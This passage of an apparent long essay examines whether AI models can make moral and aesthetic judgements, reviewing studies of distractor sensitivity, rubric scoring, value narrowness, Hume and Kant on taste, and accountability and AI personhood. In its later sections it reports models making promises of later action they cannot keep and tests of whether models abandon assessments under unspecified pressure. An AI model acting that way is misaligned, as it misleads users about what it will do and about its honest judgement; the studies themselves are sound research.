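In the study, most shifts were between 5 and 15 points, nearly always towards breaking the rule. The researchers changed who was affected, spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"), or described the victims' suffering vividly ("terrified screams"). On average, models responded most to the spelled-out benefits. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the cases responded most to family ties (12.2 points) and least to the benefits (8.3 points).

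The last comparison does not clearly count against the models. In the hostage case, everyone already knows that killing the leader saves lives, so a careful judge might see no reason to change her mind when reminded. The same is true of the screams. These changes make a reason more prominent but do not always add a new one, so a shift in a model's judgment may show only that it responds to emphasis.

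Sauter and Schirmer also report that a model can agree with people on the original cases without its judgments shifting as theirs do when the cases change. GPT-4o mini fell into the same category as the human majority (break the rule, keep it, or undecided) in 65% of cases, while a small model called OpenHermes did so in only 35%, about the rate expected from guessing. Yet OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely than GPT-4o mini's did for two of the three kinds of change. But with only 20 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and most of the reported correlations are lower. The finding is plausible but needs a larger survey to confirm it.

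### Changing something that doesn't

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test by placing morally irrelevant material before cases from existing tests, including Delphi's Norm Bank. They used 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as an account of a picnic or a picture of garbage. They left out extreme events like a death in the family, since these might excuse someone from a duty.

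The most striking result came from cases with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant text, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was on average over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that follows the moral rule. Qwen3-4B, another small model, became over 20 points more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong.

Much of the 30-point drop seems to come from putting any story before the question, rather than from the story's unpleasantness. Llama did worse after every kind of text, including the pleasant ones, and across the models, an unpleasant text lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points more than a neutral one did. This apparent sensitivity to irrelevant text is also a serious weakness.

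GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, gave much steadier answers. Unpleasant texts did not significantly shift its answers in the ambiguous dilemmas, on the Norm Bank or on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, but they did in the clear cases. The other three models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

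Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and for some it made the effect larger. Letting them reason before answering reduced it but did not remove it. The written reasoning suggests one explanation, at least for a case about a roommate. Qwen3-4B answered a question about what the user ought to do by predicting what the user would do. It noted that the earlier unpleasant experience might have put the user in a bad mood, and considered how they would then be likely to act. People in bad moods do behave worse, so this is a sensible way to predict behaviour, but it is the wrong way to decide what someone ought to do.

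People also have trouble passing this kind of test. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. A model's failure therefore doesn't show that it judges differently from us, since it may have learned our weaknesses along with our verdicts.

### Asking what matters before asking for a verdict

In all these tests, the researcher has already decided which facts go into the case. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. By their count, only one paper in their survey gave models a raw stream of information and had them pick out what was morally relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of tests that highlight the relevant features in advance and score only the verdict.

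*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) scores a model's moral reasoning rather than its verdict. For each moral dilemma, experts listed the points a good analysis should cover, and an AI judge checked how many of them a model's answer included. Scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well models did. The strongest models covered only about 60% to 75% of the points.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores underrate the models. The experts had written lists of considerations, while the models had written open-ended answers, and a good answer doesn't have to mention everything relevant. So for 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar gave each model the experts' task of writing a rubric, then checked how much of the experts' rubric the model's rubric captured.

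| Model | Score of its open-ended answers | Share of the experts' points in its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that many of the experts' points were too demanding. Some bundled two requirements into one, or specified how an answer had to make a point. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the points as too specific and reworded them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models on the same answers then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

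The same answers were scored before and after the rewording, so the whole difference comes from the scoring. The original scores were therefore a poor measure of how much the models had missed, but the new scores aren't necessarily a good one. Two of the models that took the test also rewrote it, and afterwards Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2%. The test may have become too easy, since nearly every model now does well on it. No people wrote open-ended answers, so we don't know what a philosopher would have scored.

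Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts' did, 5,748 against 2,542. Most of the difference comes from points about framing the dilemma well, giving practical steps and admitting uncertainty. The counts are much closer for points about consequences, duties, rights and roles, with 1,448 from the models and 1,330 from the experts.

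When Zhu and Lazar had the small model Llama 3.2 3B write out a list, it included 81.2% of the considerations that experts thought relevant. Shaw and colleagues had a model of the same name pick A or B immediately, and an irrelevant story shifted its verdicts by 30 points. Model size can't explain the contrast, so the difference in task probably does. A model can evidently produce the right considerations on request and still give verdicts that those considerations do not control. Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not settle whether a model's judgements rest on the right sort of reasons.

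A model's ability to list moral reasons is not very surprising, since the text it is trained on before any feedback is full of people explaining why to act one way or another. *Learning When Not to Measure* (Rathje, 2024) objects that training on feedback leaves out how people learn reasons for acting, because parents and teachers explain things as well as reward and punish. The earlier text contains many such explanations, but the model may not connect them to its verdicts.

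### A narrower range of reasons

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons that models and people give. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts each, and had an AI model reword them to make the tested models less likely to recognise them. Each tested model judged each dilemma once for every human verdict and gave a reason each time.

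The models matched the human split well when people largely agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. But asking one model 32 times is not like asking 32 people. A person with a firm view would give the same verdict every time, and her share would differ from that of an evenly divided crowd by 50 points. The growing gap is what we should expect of any consistent judge, and says little about whether the judge has good reasons. (Averaging verdicts into one label would hide the split altogether.)

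This also explains why the finding does not conflict with Strimling and colleagues' results. They asked models to predict an average, mostly for minor matters of conduct, whereas Russo and colleagues asked models for verdicts and compared the spread of those verdicts with the spread among people.

The models' reasons were more repetitive than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons by the values they mentioned, and the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same on both lists, but the models relied on the most common ones much more heavily, which could mean that they miss what is particular to a case. When the researchers prompted models with values that people tend to mention on the topic, the match with human judgements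 improved by 64.3%. The narrowness is therefore partly a matter of prompting, although a model that needs to be given the values has not identified them from the case itself.

### Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the justifications were the actual basis for the verdicts. A model might reach a verdict because of an irrelevant detail and then justify it with a good argument about autonomy.

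The same method of changing one fact at a time could test this. Suppose a model's output is that Anna was wrong to sell her car to a friend because she hid a fault in the brakes. We then change the case so that she told him about the fault. If the new verdict is just as harsh, hiding the fault probably did not lead to the original one. We can also change a fact that was not in the model's explanation, such as the friend's income. If the verdict changes, the explanation left out something that mattered.

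A verdict can have more than one sufficient reason. If Anna also charged double the market price, the model might still condemn her after we remove the hidden fault, but this would not show that its first explanation was false. We would have to remove the two reasons separately and then together, and measure how strongly the model condemns her each time instead of only recording "wrong" or "not wrong". The number of combinations grows quickly in long, realistic cases, which may be one reason researchers have preferred to grade the explanations as they stand.

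People's explanations can also be inaccurate. Someone who was kinder because of a pleasant smell probably wouldn't mention the smell. Snoswell and colleagues still have good reason to want accurate explanations from models, because other people rely on those explanations. If a model's explanation is that deception made the sale wrong, we expect its verdict in the next case to count deception as wrong too.

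### Tracking reasons or tracking people

A model might pass all of these tests just by predicting people's verdicts well. People's verdicts on Anna depend on whether she hid the fault, so a model that predicts those verdicts must also respond to whether she hid it. Changing a relevant fact therefore can't distinguish a model that tracks the reasons for a verdict from one that only predicts the verdicts of people who track those reasons.

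Predicting a verdict and judging the case itself give different answers when people make mistakes, as when journals reject good papers. Suppose we tell a model that a group of raters sat in a foul-smelling room, and that such rooms make people judge more harshly. We then ask how harshly the raters judged Anna, and separately how wrong her action was. The smell should affect only the first answer. A model that gave the same answer to both questions would be predicting the raters' verdict each time. If it instead let the bias affect only the first answer, across many biases and many unfamiliar cases, we would have good grounds to say that its verdicts respond to reasons, and it could be right about Anna when most of the raters were wrong.

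That would be considerably more than Delphi's 92.8% could show. But each of these tests ends when the model answers. If Anna objects that she didn't know about the brakes, the researcher can add that fact and rerun the case, but nobody has to answer her, and the model's first verdict didn't commit it to anything it would now have to withdraw.

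## Does a judgement of taste require the judge's own response?

We can read an accurate account of the sale and decide that Anna wronged her friend. But an accurate account of a poem, with its subject, metre and number of lines, doesn't seem to be enough for us to call the poem beautiful. Apparently we have to read the poem and see how we respond to it. If so, a model that has no response to poems can't judge them, however often it agrees with the editors. The two classic accounts of taste, both from the eighteenth century, start from the judge's own response but differ on how much the judgement depends on it.

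### Five marks of a good critic

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), holds that beauty belongs to the feeling of pleasure that things produce in us, not to the things themselves. He still denies that everyone's feeling is equally right. Nobody, he says, takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet Ogilby with Milton, any more than someone who thinks a molehill is as high as a mountain. He explains this by arguing that some qualities are naturally fitted to please, and that people often miss the pleasure because something interferes, as a fever interferes with the palate.

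Hume therefore looks for the standard in the judges who suffer least from such interference. They have good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and their "joint verdict" is the standard of taste. This would be circular if we could recognise good critics only by their liking good works. Hume replies that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. We can also investigate whether a learned evaluator has them.

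Practice means long experience of a particular art and several readings of the work being judged. A model can easily have more experience than any critic, but that experience may be of the wrong art, as HPSv2.1's poor results on flyers and logos suggested. Reward models learn mostly from comparisons, but a model that had only ever compared weak poems would probably overrate a slightly less weak one. Hume makes the same prediction about a person who has seen only crude paintings.

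A model has no friends or rivals among the poets to prejudice it. But Hume also asks critics to set aside the habits of their own age and adopt the point of view of the author's intended audience. A model trained on the raters of one decade may have only that decade's habits. Good sense includes seeing how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. Researchers could test a model for this by moving a stanza to a place where it ruins the poem's argument and checking whether the model scores the poem lower.

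Delicacy is the hardest to assess. Hume explains it with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom of the emptied barrel.

The key proves that the two men detected something real, which a laboratory instrument might also have done. It doesn't prove that the wine was good or that a taste of leather makes wine worse. To judge those things, we have to rely on what people with healthy palates enjoy. A model trained on thousands of tasters' verdicts could learn to detect leather and lower its score accordingly, without disliking anything. It would have the discrimination that delicacy requires, but its scores would depend on the tasters' dislikes.

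This substitute works as long as the old dislikes are a good guide. In Hume's view, the rules of art are only generalisations about what has pleased people. Critics of his time considered Ariosto's improbable stories and constant interruptions faults, and Hume thought Ariosto pleased readers in spite of them. But he adds that if readers did enjoy these things, they could not be faults, however unexpected the pleasure. A reader can find this out by enjoying a poem she expected to dislike. A model that had learned the old rules from past verdicts would keep marking such poems down until readers who enjoyed them supplied new verdicts.

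A judge's own feelings also matter where there is no standard. Hume suggests that a man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that none of these preferences is a mistake. People choose a favourite author, he says, as they choose a friend, from a similarity of temperament. Suppose a model learns from equal numbers of readers of each age, and the youngest and oldest both rank Horace second. The model will put Horace first, because two thirds of the readers prefer him to Ovid and two thirds prefer him to Tacitus. Its first choice will then match a forty-year-old's, but only because of how the readers' rankings combine.

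### Why a poll cannot replace judging

Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), also bases judgements of beauty on the judge's own pleasure. The pleasure must be disinterested, meaning it doesn't depend on wanting the thing to exist. Asked whether a palace is beautiful, someone might answer that he dislikes buildings made to be stared at, that the rich wasted the people's labour on it, or that on a desert island he would be content with a hut. Kant accepts all these remarks but thinks none of them answers the question, which is whether merely contemplating the palace pleases the person being asked.

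Kant holds that anyone who calls a poem beautiful demands that others agree. His reason is that the pleasure they take in the poem doesn't come from their private wants, so they expect everyone to feel it. It would therefore be ridiculous to call a poem "beautiful for me".

A person who makes a judgement of taste can't prove that others should agree with him. Kant says that if someone read him a poem he disliked and cited famous critics to show that it obeyed every rule, he would refuse to listen and suppose that the rules were wrong or did not apply. Similarly, if a cook listed the ingredients of a dish and Kant liked them all, Kant would still have to taste the dish before judging it.

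Kant holds that a poll can't settle a judgement of taste any more than an argument can, even though the judgement claims everyone's agreement. A poll shows what has pleased people, whereas someone who calls a poem beautiful claims that it should please them. Kant contrasts taste with eyesight. If I see a wood in the distance and everyone else sees a town, their reports can be enough to show that it is a town. If a hundred people praise a building that doesn't please me, I may reasonably suspect that I have seen too few buildings. But I can't base my judgement on their pleasure, which can at most make me look again.

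Kant's other example is a young poet who thinks his poem is good, although the public and his friends disagree. He may change the poem to win their approval while privately thinking they are wrong. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, he gives up his old opinion of his own accord. Taste requires this kind of autonomy. If he had adopted his friends' opinion, he would have reached the right verdict without judging the poem.

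Generalising from earlier cases does not count as judging either. Someone who has admired many tulips and concludes that all tulips are beautiful has made what Kant calls a logical judgement. To make a judgement of taste, she has to look at the particular tulip she is judging. A reward model's score for a new poem resembles her generalisation because it extends a pattern in verdicts on other poems.

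Kant says that taste needs other people's examples more than any other faculty does. He distinguishes followers, who go back to the sources their predecessors drew on, from imitators, who copy the results. A student editor can read the magazine's whole archive and then judge the next poem for herself, because she has the same powers of imagination and understanding as the editors before her. In Kant's theory, the pleasure of beauty comes from the free play of these two powers. A model trained on the archive starts from the results of the earlier editors' judgements.

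Kant says that beauty exists only for beings that are both animal and rational. Purely rational spirits could recognise what is good but not what is beautiful, and a model without feelings would be in the same position. It would not be partial to a palace, because it would have no desire for one. But Kant requires a pleasure that is free of interest, and a lack of interest doesn't produce that pleasure.

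### What kind of response does judging need?

These accounts suggest an argument against learned evaluators:

1. A judgement of taste expresses the judge's own response to the object.
2. A learned evaluator responds only to a record of other people's responses.
3. So a learned evaluator reports taste and does not exercise it.

The record of human evaluations shapes the model during training, but when the model scores a new poem, its input is the poem. It is therefore inaccurate to say that the model judges only from the record. Its score would probably change if someone swapped the poem for another, whereas a person who praises a film he knows only from reviews would give the same praise even if the cinema showed a completely different film under the same title.

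A closer comparison is a radio programmer who listens carefully to every new song, enjoys none of them, and reliably picks the ones her listeners will love. She responds to the songs themselves, so the argument excludes her only if a judgement of taste requires a felt response. Even then, it excludes the model only if the model feels nothing. Training doesn't require the model to feel anything, because the loss measures only how well its scores fit the verdicts. This is a reason to doubt that the model has feelings, but it doesn't prove that it lacks them.

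*De gustibus est disputandum*, by Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz, reports some evidence on what people mean by "good taste", which bears on whether the programmer has it. The researchers surveyed 241 Americans and asked those who distinguished better from worse taste to define good taste. Of the 224 who did so, 15 described an ability to choose or guess what will please others, which is the programmer's skill. That is a small minority, but the researchers didn't ask them whether good taste requires enjoyment. They leave open whether someone who has learned to recognise good art but can't enjoy it has good taste.

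### Praising a film one has not seen

Paul's case belongs to a debate about aesthetic testimony, other people's word on whether something is beautiful or good as art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* traces the debate back to the claim that a hundred voices can't force anyone to find a building beautiful. In 1980 the philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the modern version, the acquaintance principle, according to which judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks why anyone should then read film critics, if nothing a critic says can justify the reader's own judgement of the film.

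The principle explains why Paul misleads us if he says "It's a beautiful film" but not if he says "It's supposed to be beautiful". But if the critics are reliable, he may well know that the film is good, and he would be sensible to buy a ticket and recommend it to a friend. Opponents of the principle also point to conceptual art, where a description can sometimes convey everything that matters. A defender can concede that Paul has knowledge and deny only that he has made a judgement of taste. On that view, a model that had only reviews to go on could still be an excellent source of information about films.

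Critics may also be useful because they tell us what to look for. Urano and Thompson, in *Selective social influence on aesthetic evaluations via natural language testimony*, tested how people use one another's opinions of photographs. The main stage has results for 147 participants, who each wrote evaluations of ten photographs. For five of the photographs, they first saw either a caption or an evaluation by somebody else. A language model then rated how similar the texts were from 0 to 10.

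People who had read the same evaluation overlapped more in the details they mentioned than people who had read none (3.53 against 3.25), but they were no more alike in how positive or negative they were (5.59 against 5.60). They seem to have noticed what the earlier writer noticed and then judged for themselves. The difference in overlap is small, though, and some people may have reused the earlier writer's wording. Their opinions also moved somewhat towards the one they had read, so they were not entirely independent.

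If criticism works this way, a critic can be useful without feeling anything. A model might point out that a poem's rhymes stop when the speaker starts to lie, and a reader who had missed this could reread the poem and find it better as a result. The reader would then supply the response that the model could not. Hume observed that many people with a weak sense of beauty can still enjoy a fine touch once somebody points it out.

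Nguyen (2020), in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, gives a reason not to simply defer to whoever judges best. He sees a conflict between wanting our aesthetic judgements to be correct, which is a reason to defer to experts, and wanting to reach them by our own efforts. He resolves it by comparing appreciation to a game. Someone who copies the printed solution into a crossword gets every word right but misses the point of doing crosswords. Similarly, we aim at correct judgements of films largely for the sake of the attention and thought that go into reaching them. Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, adds that the testimony we refuse is perfectly usable, and that we avoid it because we have adopted social norms against it.

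Some critics agree with Nguyen that the purpose is appreciation but see no need for his comparison with games. They argue that watching a film is how one appreciates it, so we need no special rule against relying on reviews. On both views, a person who accepts a model's verdict in place of her own misses out on appreciation, though the verdict may be correct. Unlike a filmgoer, an editor with thousands of submissions wants good poems for her magazine and can't linger over every one. Nguyen's explanation gives her little reason not to let a model do the first sorting.

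### Matching the critics and being one of them

Defenders of machine judgement can also use Hume's theory. He thinks that few people are qualified to judge art, because most lack practice or delicacy or have some prejudice, and their feelings then mislead them. If the standard is what good critics agree on, a model that predicts their agreement could be right more often than most people who feel a response to the work. It could draw on more poems than any critic has read, and friendship would not bias it. This is credible because a small model trained on designers' choices matched a panel about as often as a single designer did.

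A model could match the critics' verdicts without being one of the critics. Hume compares beauty to colour, which we ascribe to things according to how they look in daylight to people with healthy eyes. Imagine a woman, colour-blind from birth, who sorts tomatoes with a light meter she calibrated against the judgements of people with normal sight. She sorts them correctly, and at dusk she does better than they do. It would be pedantic to deny that she knows which tomatoes are red. But if the meter disagreed with everyone else in good daylight, she would recalibrate it.

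The model stands in the same relation to good critics. Suppose it gives a high score to a neglected poet. The critics would have a reason to reread him, but if careful rereading moved none of them, on this theory the score would be mistaken. The model can detect their standard, perhaps very accurately, but its scores don't help determine what the standard is. Adding its score to the critics' joint verdict would count their past responses twice.

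How much this matters depends on how one reads Hume. If a poem is good because the critics say so, they differ sharply from a model that predicts their verdict. But Hume also writes that Sancho's relatives would have had the same delicacy if nobody had emptied the barrel, which suggests that the critics, like the model, detect what is fitted to please people in good condition. The critics do this through their own pleasure, while the model uses a record of such pleasure. On either reading, somebody has to feel the pleasure, or there would be nothing to detect, but not every judge has to. A community of unfeeling models would therefore have no standard of beauty of its own, though one such model among human editors could still judge well by theirs.

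Kant would reject this compromise, because he thinks even unanimous agreement among the best critics proves nothing about beauty. His objection to the model is therefore stronger, but it also depends more on his description of what people do when they call something beautiful.

### Do people claim that others should agree?

Cova and Pain's 2012 survey, which cast doubt on that description, had only 80 participants, all students in Paris. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, put a similar question to 2,392 people in 19 countries. Participants described something they found very beautiful and then imagined meeting a person who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that one of the two was correct and the other was not. Another 41% said that both were correct, and 52% said that neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness.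 The answer that only one was correct was the least popular in every region, ranging from 4.8% in Europe to 22.0% in South and Southeast Asia.

The wording of the question may have affected the answers, because if I say that I find a painting beautiful and you say that you don't, we may both be telling the truth about ourselves. Cova and colleagues therefore ran a further study, in which one group considered a disagreement over whether a distant tower was round. In that group, 70.2% said that one person was correct, compared with 13% for a painting. But the speaker said "I think" about the tower and "I find" about the painting, which makes the remark about the painting sound more personal. When the researchers changed that remark to "This painting is beautiful", the share rose to 23.3%. Wording explains part of the result, but probably not most of it.

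The question also covers only one kind of disagreement. Hume expected people to treat tastes as equal when the works are close in quality, but not when they are as unequal as Ogilby's and Milton's. A survey that asked about a greeting-card verse and a Milton sonnet might get very different answers.

People talk as if some tastes were better than others. In the study by Bonard and colleagues, 93% of participants had said or thought that one person had better taste than another, and 92.5% believed that people can improve their taste, most often by being exposed to varied works or learning about them. But they meant different things by good taste. A quarter of those who defined it said it meant liking what they liked, and about as many (25.9%) described an ability to tell good art from bad or a liking for good art. Another 14.7% mentioned what most people approve of, and only three mentioned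 experts.

So the 93% can't show that people secretly believe in correct and incorrect judgements of beauty. Some may, as defenders of the traditional view suggest, but Cova and colleagues reply that these defenders must then explain why people deny it when asked. The way people talk may also have other explanations. Someone arguing about a painting may be trying to get the other person to see it as they do. A charge of bad taste may be about character, as when someone enjoys racist jokes. That explanation fits the American survey, where 15.6% of definitions of bad taste mentioned liking things that are harmful, immoral or offensive.

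If people who call something beautiful don't ordinarily demand that others agree, we can't exclude a model for being unable to make that demand, and part of Kant's case against it fails. The part about the judge's own pleasure becomes stronger, because if "this is beautiful" only expresses the speaker's enjoyment, a speaker that enjoys nothing has nothing to express. The defence based on Hume becomes weaker, since it needs a standard that good critics share. A model could still predict what a particular person will enjoy. By the definition of the quarter who say good taste is liking what they like, a music service that had learned their habits would have good taste, but its taste would differ for each subscriber.

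## Must a participant answer for its judgements?

A critic has to answer for what she writes about a poem, whether or not she has to enjoy it. A model that scores poems normally doesn't have to answer for its scores, and some philosophers conclude from this that it takes no part in judging, however good the scores are.

Schlangen illustrates his distinction between norm conformance and norm participation with a simpler judgement. A woman looks past her friend's shoulder and says, "There is a tiger." This commits her to believing that there is a tiger and to having good grounds for the belief. It also commits her to the animal being a mammal and a living thing. If the animal turns out to be Tibby, an oversized tabby cat, she has to take back "tiger" but can keep "mammal".

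An image-captioning model can learn to output the same sentence when given a picture of a tiger. As long as the model is accurate, it conforms to the norm for using the word "tiger", but the woman also participates in that norm. If someone asks her why she said "tiger", she can point to the stripes. The other person can reply that the stripes are only shadows, so the norm doesn't apply, or question the norm itself ("Says who?").

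People take part in such exchanges almost from the time they start to talk. In a 1986 study that Schlangen cites, about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to repair, the linguists' term for sorting out a failed message. Adults still do this, and a study across several languages found an attempt at repair about every 1.4 minutes. Two people may also settle on their own word for something, which Schlangen regards as a local norm. Occasionally people dispute what a word means. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables for tax purposes, and it followed ordinary usage rather than botany.

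Schlangen argues that few fields have a single set of correct labels. This is a reply to the objection, which assumes such a set, that if a model never mislabelled anything, nobody would have grounds to correct it and we couldn't distinguish its conformance from participation. No authoritative list could settle which plants are weeds, for example. If one gardener wants clover in her lawn and her neighbour digs it out of his, a model that always agrees with her will be wrong by his standard.

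This reply works better for poems than for formal proofs, where a correct verdict may be all we want. A model that predicted each gardener's judgements separately would also be right about what each calls a weed. But if the two were arguing over the clover on their shared border, its predictions would only describe their disagreement.

### Keeping score over one poem

The philosopher Robert Brandom gave a more detailed account of what a speaker takes on by making a claim. As Fenoglio summarises it in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), conversation is a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which people keep score of one another's claims. A speaker who asserts something commits herself to it and to what follows from it. Her listeners also assess whether she is entitled to the claim, which roughly means whether she has adequate grounds for it. If someone gives a good reason to doubt it,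 she has to answer that reason or withdraw the claim.

Imagine that an editor and a model disagree about a poem in which a father falls off a ladder. If we treat the model's outputs as moves in the game, its score might develop like this:

| Move | The model's commitments | Its entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output calls the poem weak because the metre is careless, and cites a break in the rhythm in line 9. | The poem is weak, the metre is careless, and the rhythm breaks in line 9. | It has entitlement to all three until someone challenges them. |
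| The editor objects that the father falls in line 9, so the break may be deliberate. | No change. | "Careless" and "weak" now need a defence. The break itself is not in dispute. |
| The next output adds that the rhythm also breaks in lines 4 and 11, where nothing similar happens. | It adds breaks in lines 4 and 11. | It regains entitlement to "careless" and "weak" if the new claims are true. |
| The editor shows that line 4 is regular if "fire" has two syllables, as it does in line 2. | No change. | It loses entitlement to the claim about line 4, and "careless" rests on line 11 alone. |
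| The last output withdraws "weak", "careless" and the claim about line 4, but keeps the criticism of line 11. | The rhythm breaks in lines 9 and 11. | It has entitlement to both. |

The editor also has a score. She is now committed to "fire" having two syllables in this poem, and if line 12 scans only when the word has one, she owes an explanation. The model's final output doesn't commit it to the poem being good, because the editor showed only that its argument for "weak" had failed. If it had called the poem a masterpiece after her first objection, it would have conceded far more than she had argued for.

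Current language models could probably produce every output in the table. The difficulty arises when the editor opens a new conversation the next day and the model again calls the metre careless because of line 4. A human assistant who did this would be going back on a concession, and her colleagues would hold it against her. The model's concession doesn't carry over unless the software stores the earlier exchange. It is also unclear whether the score belongs to the conversation, the model or the company that runs it.

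Promises raise the same problem more plainly. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) thought a chatbot's promise to help if your bicycle breaks down "seems destined to fail" if the chatbot doesn't understand what the promise involves or can't keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests how models respond to requests for later action, such as a reminder, when they have no means of acting later and nobody has told them so. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, failed in 45.9% of responses, while GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. When GPT-6.1 Sol had a scheduling tool, it left only 1.2% of its commitments with nothing to back them. Both GPT-6.1 Sol figures may be flattering, because the model graded its own replies. Still, better training and the right tools can apparently supply part of what chatbots lacked in 2022.

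### Can behaviour prove standing?

Fenoglio argues that no such improvement could make a model a participant. He holds that when people use language models, only the people enforce standards of correctness and are accountable for what they do with the outputs. An output's standing also comes from the people who take it up. It has none if nobody reads it, and it counts only as a rejected move if somebody reads and rejects it. On this view, people would forget these points more easily with a more capable model, but the points would still hold.

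Fenoglio's reason is that standing is a position, not an ability. Someone could keep perfect accounts for a chess club without being its treasurer, because only the club can appoint her. Similarly, having standing means occupying a place in a practice whose members can challenge one another's claims, penalise one another and withdraw entitlements. He concludes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", and supports this with Kripke's argument about rule-following.

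Benchmark results therefore cannot refute his claim, but other evidence could. Just as we can find out who the club's treasurer is by reading its minutes, we could find out whether editors record a model's concessions, hold it to them and trust it less after bad answers. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could place artificial systems in such a position. He rules out only that a system could get there through its own performance.

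Fenoglio is less clear about what would count as a change in the practice. People already argue with chatbots and remind them of what they wrote earlier. He regards much of this as projection, in which people attribute to the machine something that exists only on their own side. But if all such treatment is projection, no change in how people treat a model, including through future institutions, could give it standing. He needs a way to distinguish treating something as a participant from mistaking it for one.

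If Kripke's argument shows that no fact about an isolated system gives it standing, it shows the same about an isolated person, so people must also owe their standing to how others treat them. A person's judgement also needs someone to take it up, since a critic's letter that nobody opens has no effect on the debate. The critic differs from a model because she also assesses other people's replies and is accountable for what she writes. Models can now assess people's work too, though Fenoglio would reply that their assessments count only once a person accepts them. His case therefore rests mainly on accountability, and societies have often decided for practical reasons what to hold accountable.

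### Companies, ships and children

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, agree that communities confer standing and see this as a reason to consider conferring some of it on AI systems. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble to solve particular problems. An AI agent might be able to sign contracts and be liable for damages without having a vote, and nobody would first have to settle whether it was conscious. They are especially concerned about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner has died, and then causes harm for which no responsible person can be found.

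The law has handled similar problems before without requiring anyone to believe that a company, a ship or a river has a mind. A company is an abstraction, but people can deal with it and sue it because it has a registration, a headquarters and designated agents. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage it caused, because its owners may be far away or hidden behind other companies. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the law recognises as an ancestor of the local Māori people.

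These cases show that a society can make something liable without examining what goes on inside it, but they don't show that it can make something a judge. A court can sell the ship, but the ship can't explain why it hit the pier. A company can give explanations through its employees, and people speak for the river. A language model, unlike the ship, can output reasons on request, but there may be little for a court to seize. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent under sanction could copy itself and start again with new credentials, so they suggest registering agents to give each a lasting identity. The poet would then have somewhere to send her complaint about line 4, but registration would not ensure that anything there could deal with the complaint on its merits.

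Children are a closer comparison, because adults treat them as participants before they qualify. A parent asks a two-year-old why she hit her brother long before she can give much of an answer, and being asked for reasons is part of how she learns to give them. Leibo and colleagues note that people in Western societies start with very few rights and responsibilities and gain more as they grow up. While a child is young, her parents pay for what she breaks. A society can therefore give someone partial standing while other people still answer for most of what she does.

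Correcting a child works because she remembers the correction and it changes how she behaves next time. A correction to a chatbot often lasts only for the conversation, unless the software stores it or the developers later train on it. Even when a correction lasts, its value depends on whether the model accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones, which researchers can test.

### Good reasons and bare pressure

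An editor can challenge a verdict by giving a reason, such as the father's fall in line 9, or just by asking, "Are you sure?" A participant who is given a reason should examine it and revise her verdict as far as it requires, however junior the person who gives it. If someone only expresses doubt, the participant should check her work and state her grounds, but keep her verdict unless she finds a fault.

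Some challenges fall between the two. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a test in which a student tells a model that a teaching assistant has found something wrong with her results, but not what it is. The researchers record whether the model changes its assessment, whether it places the supposed fault somewhere else, and whether it asks for the assistant's evidence. Asking is the sensible response, since the assistant may well have found a real mistake.

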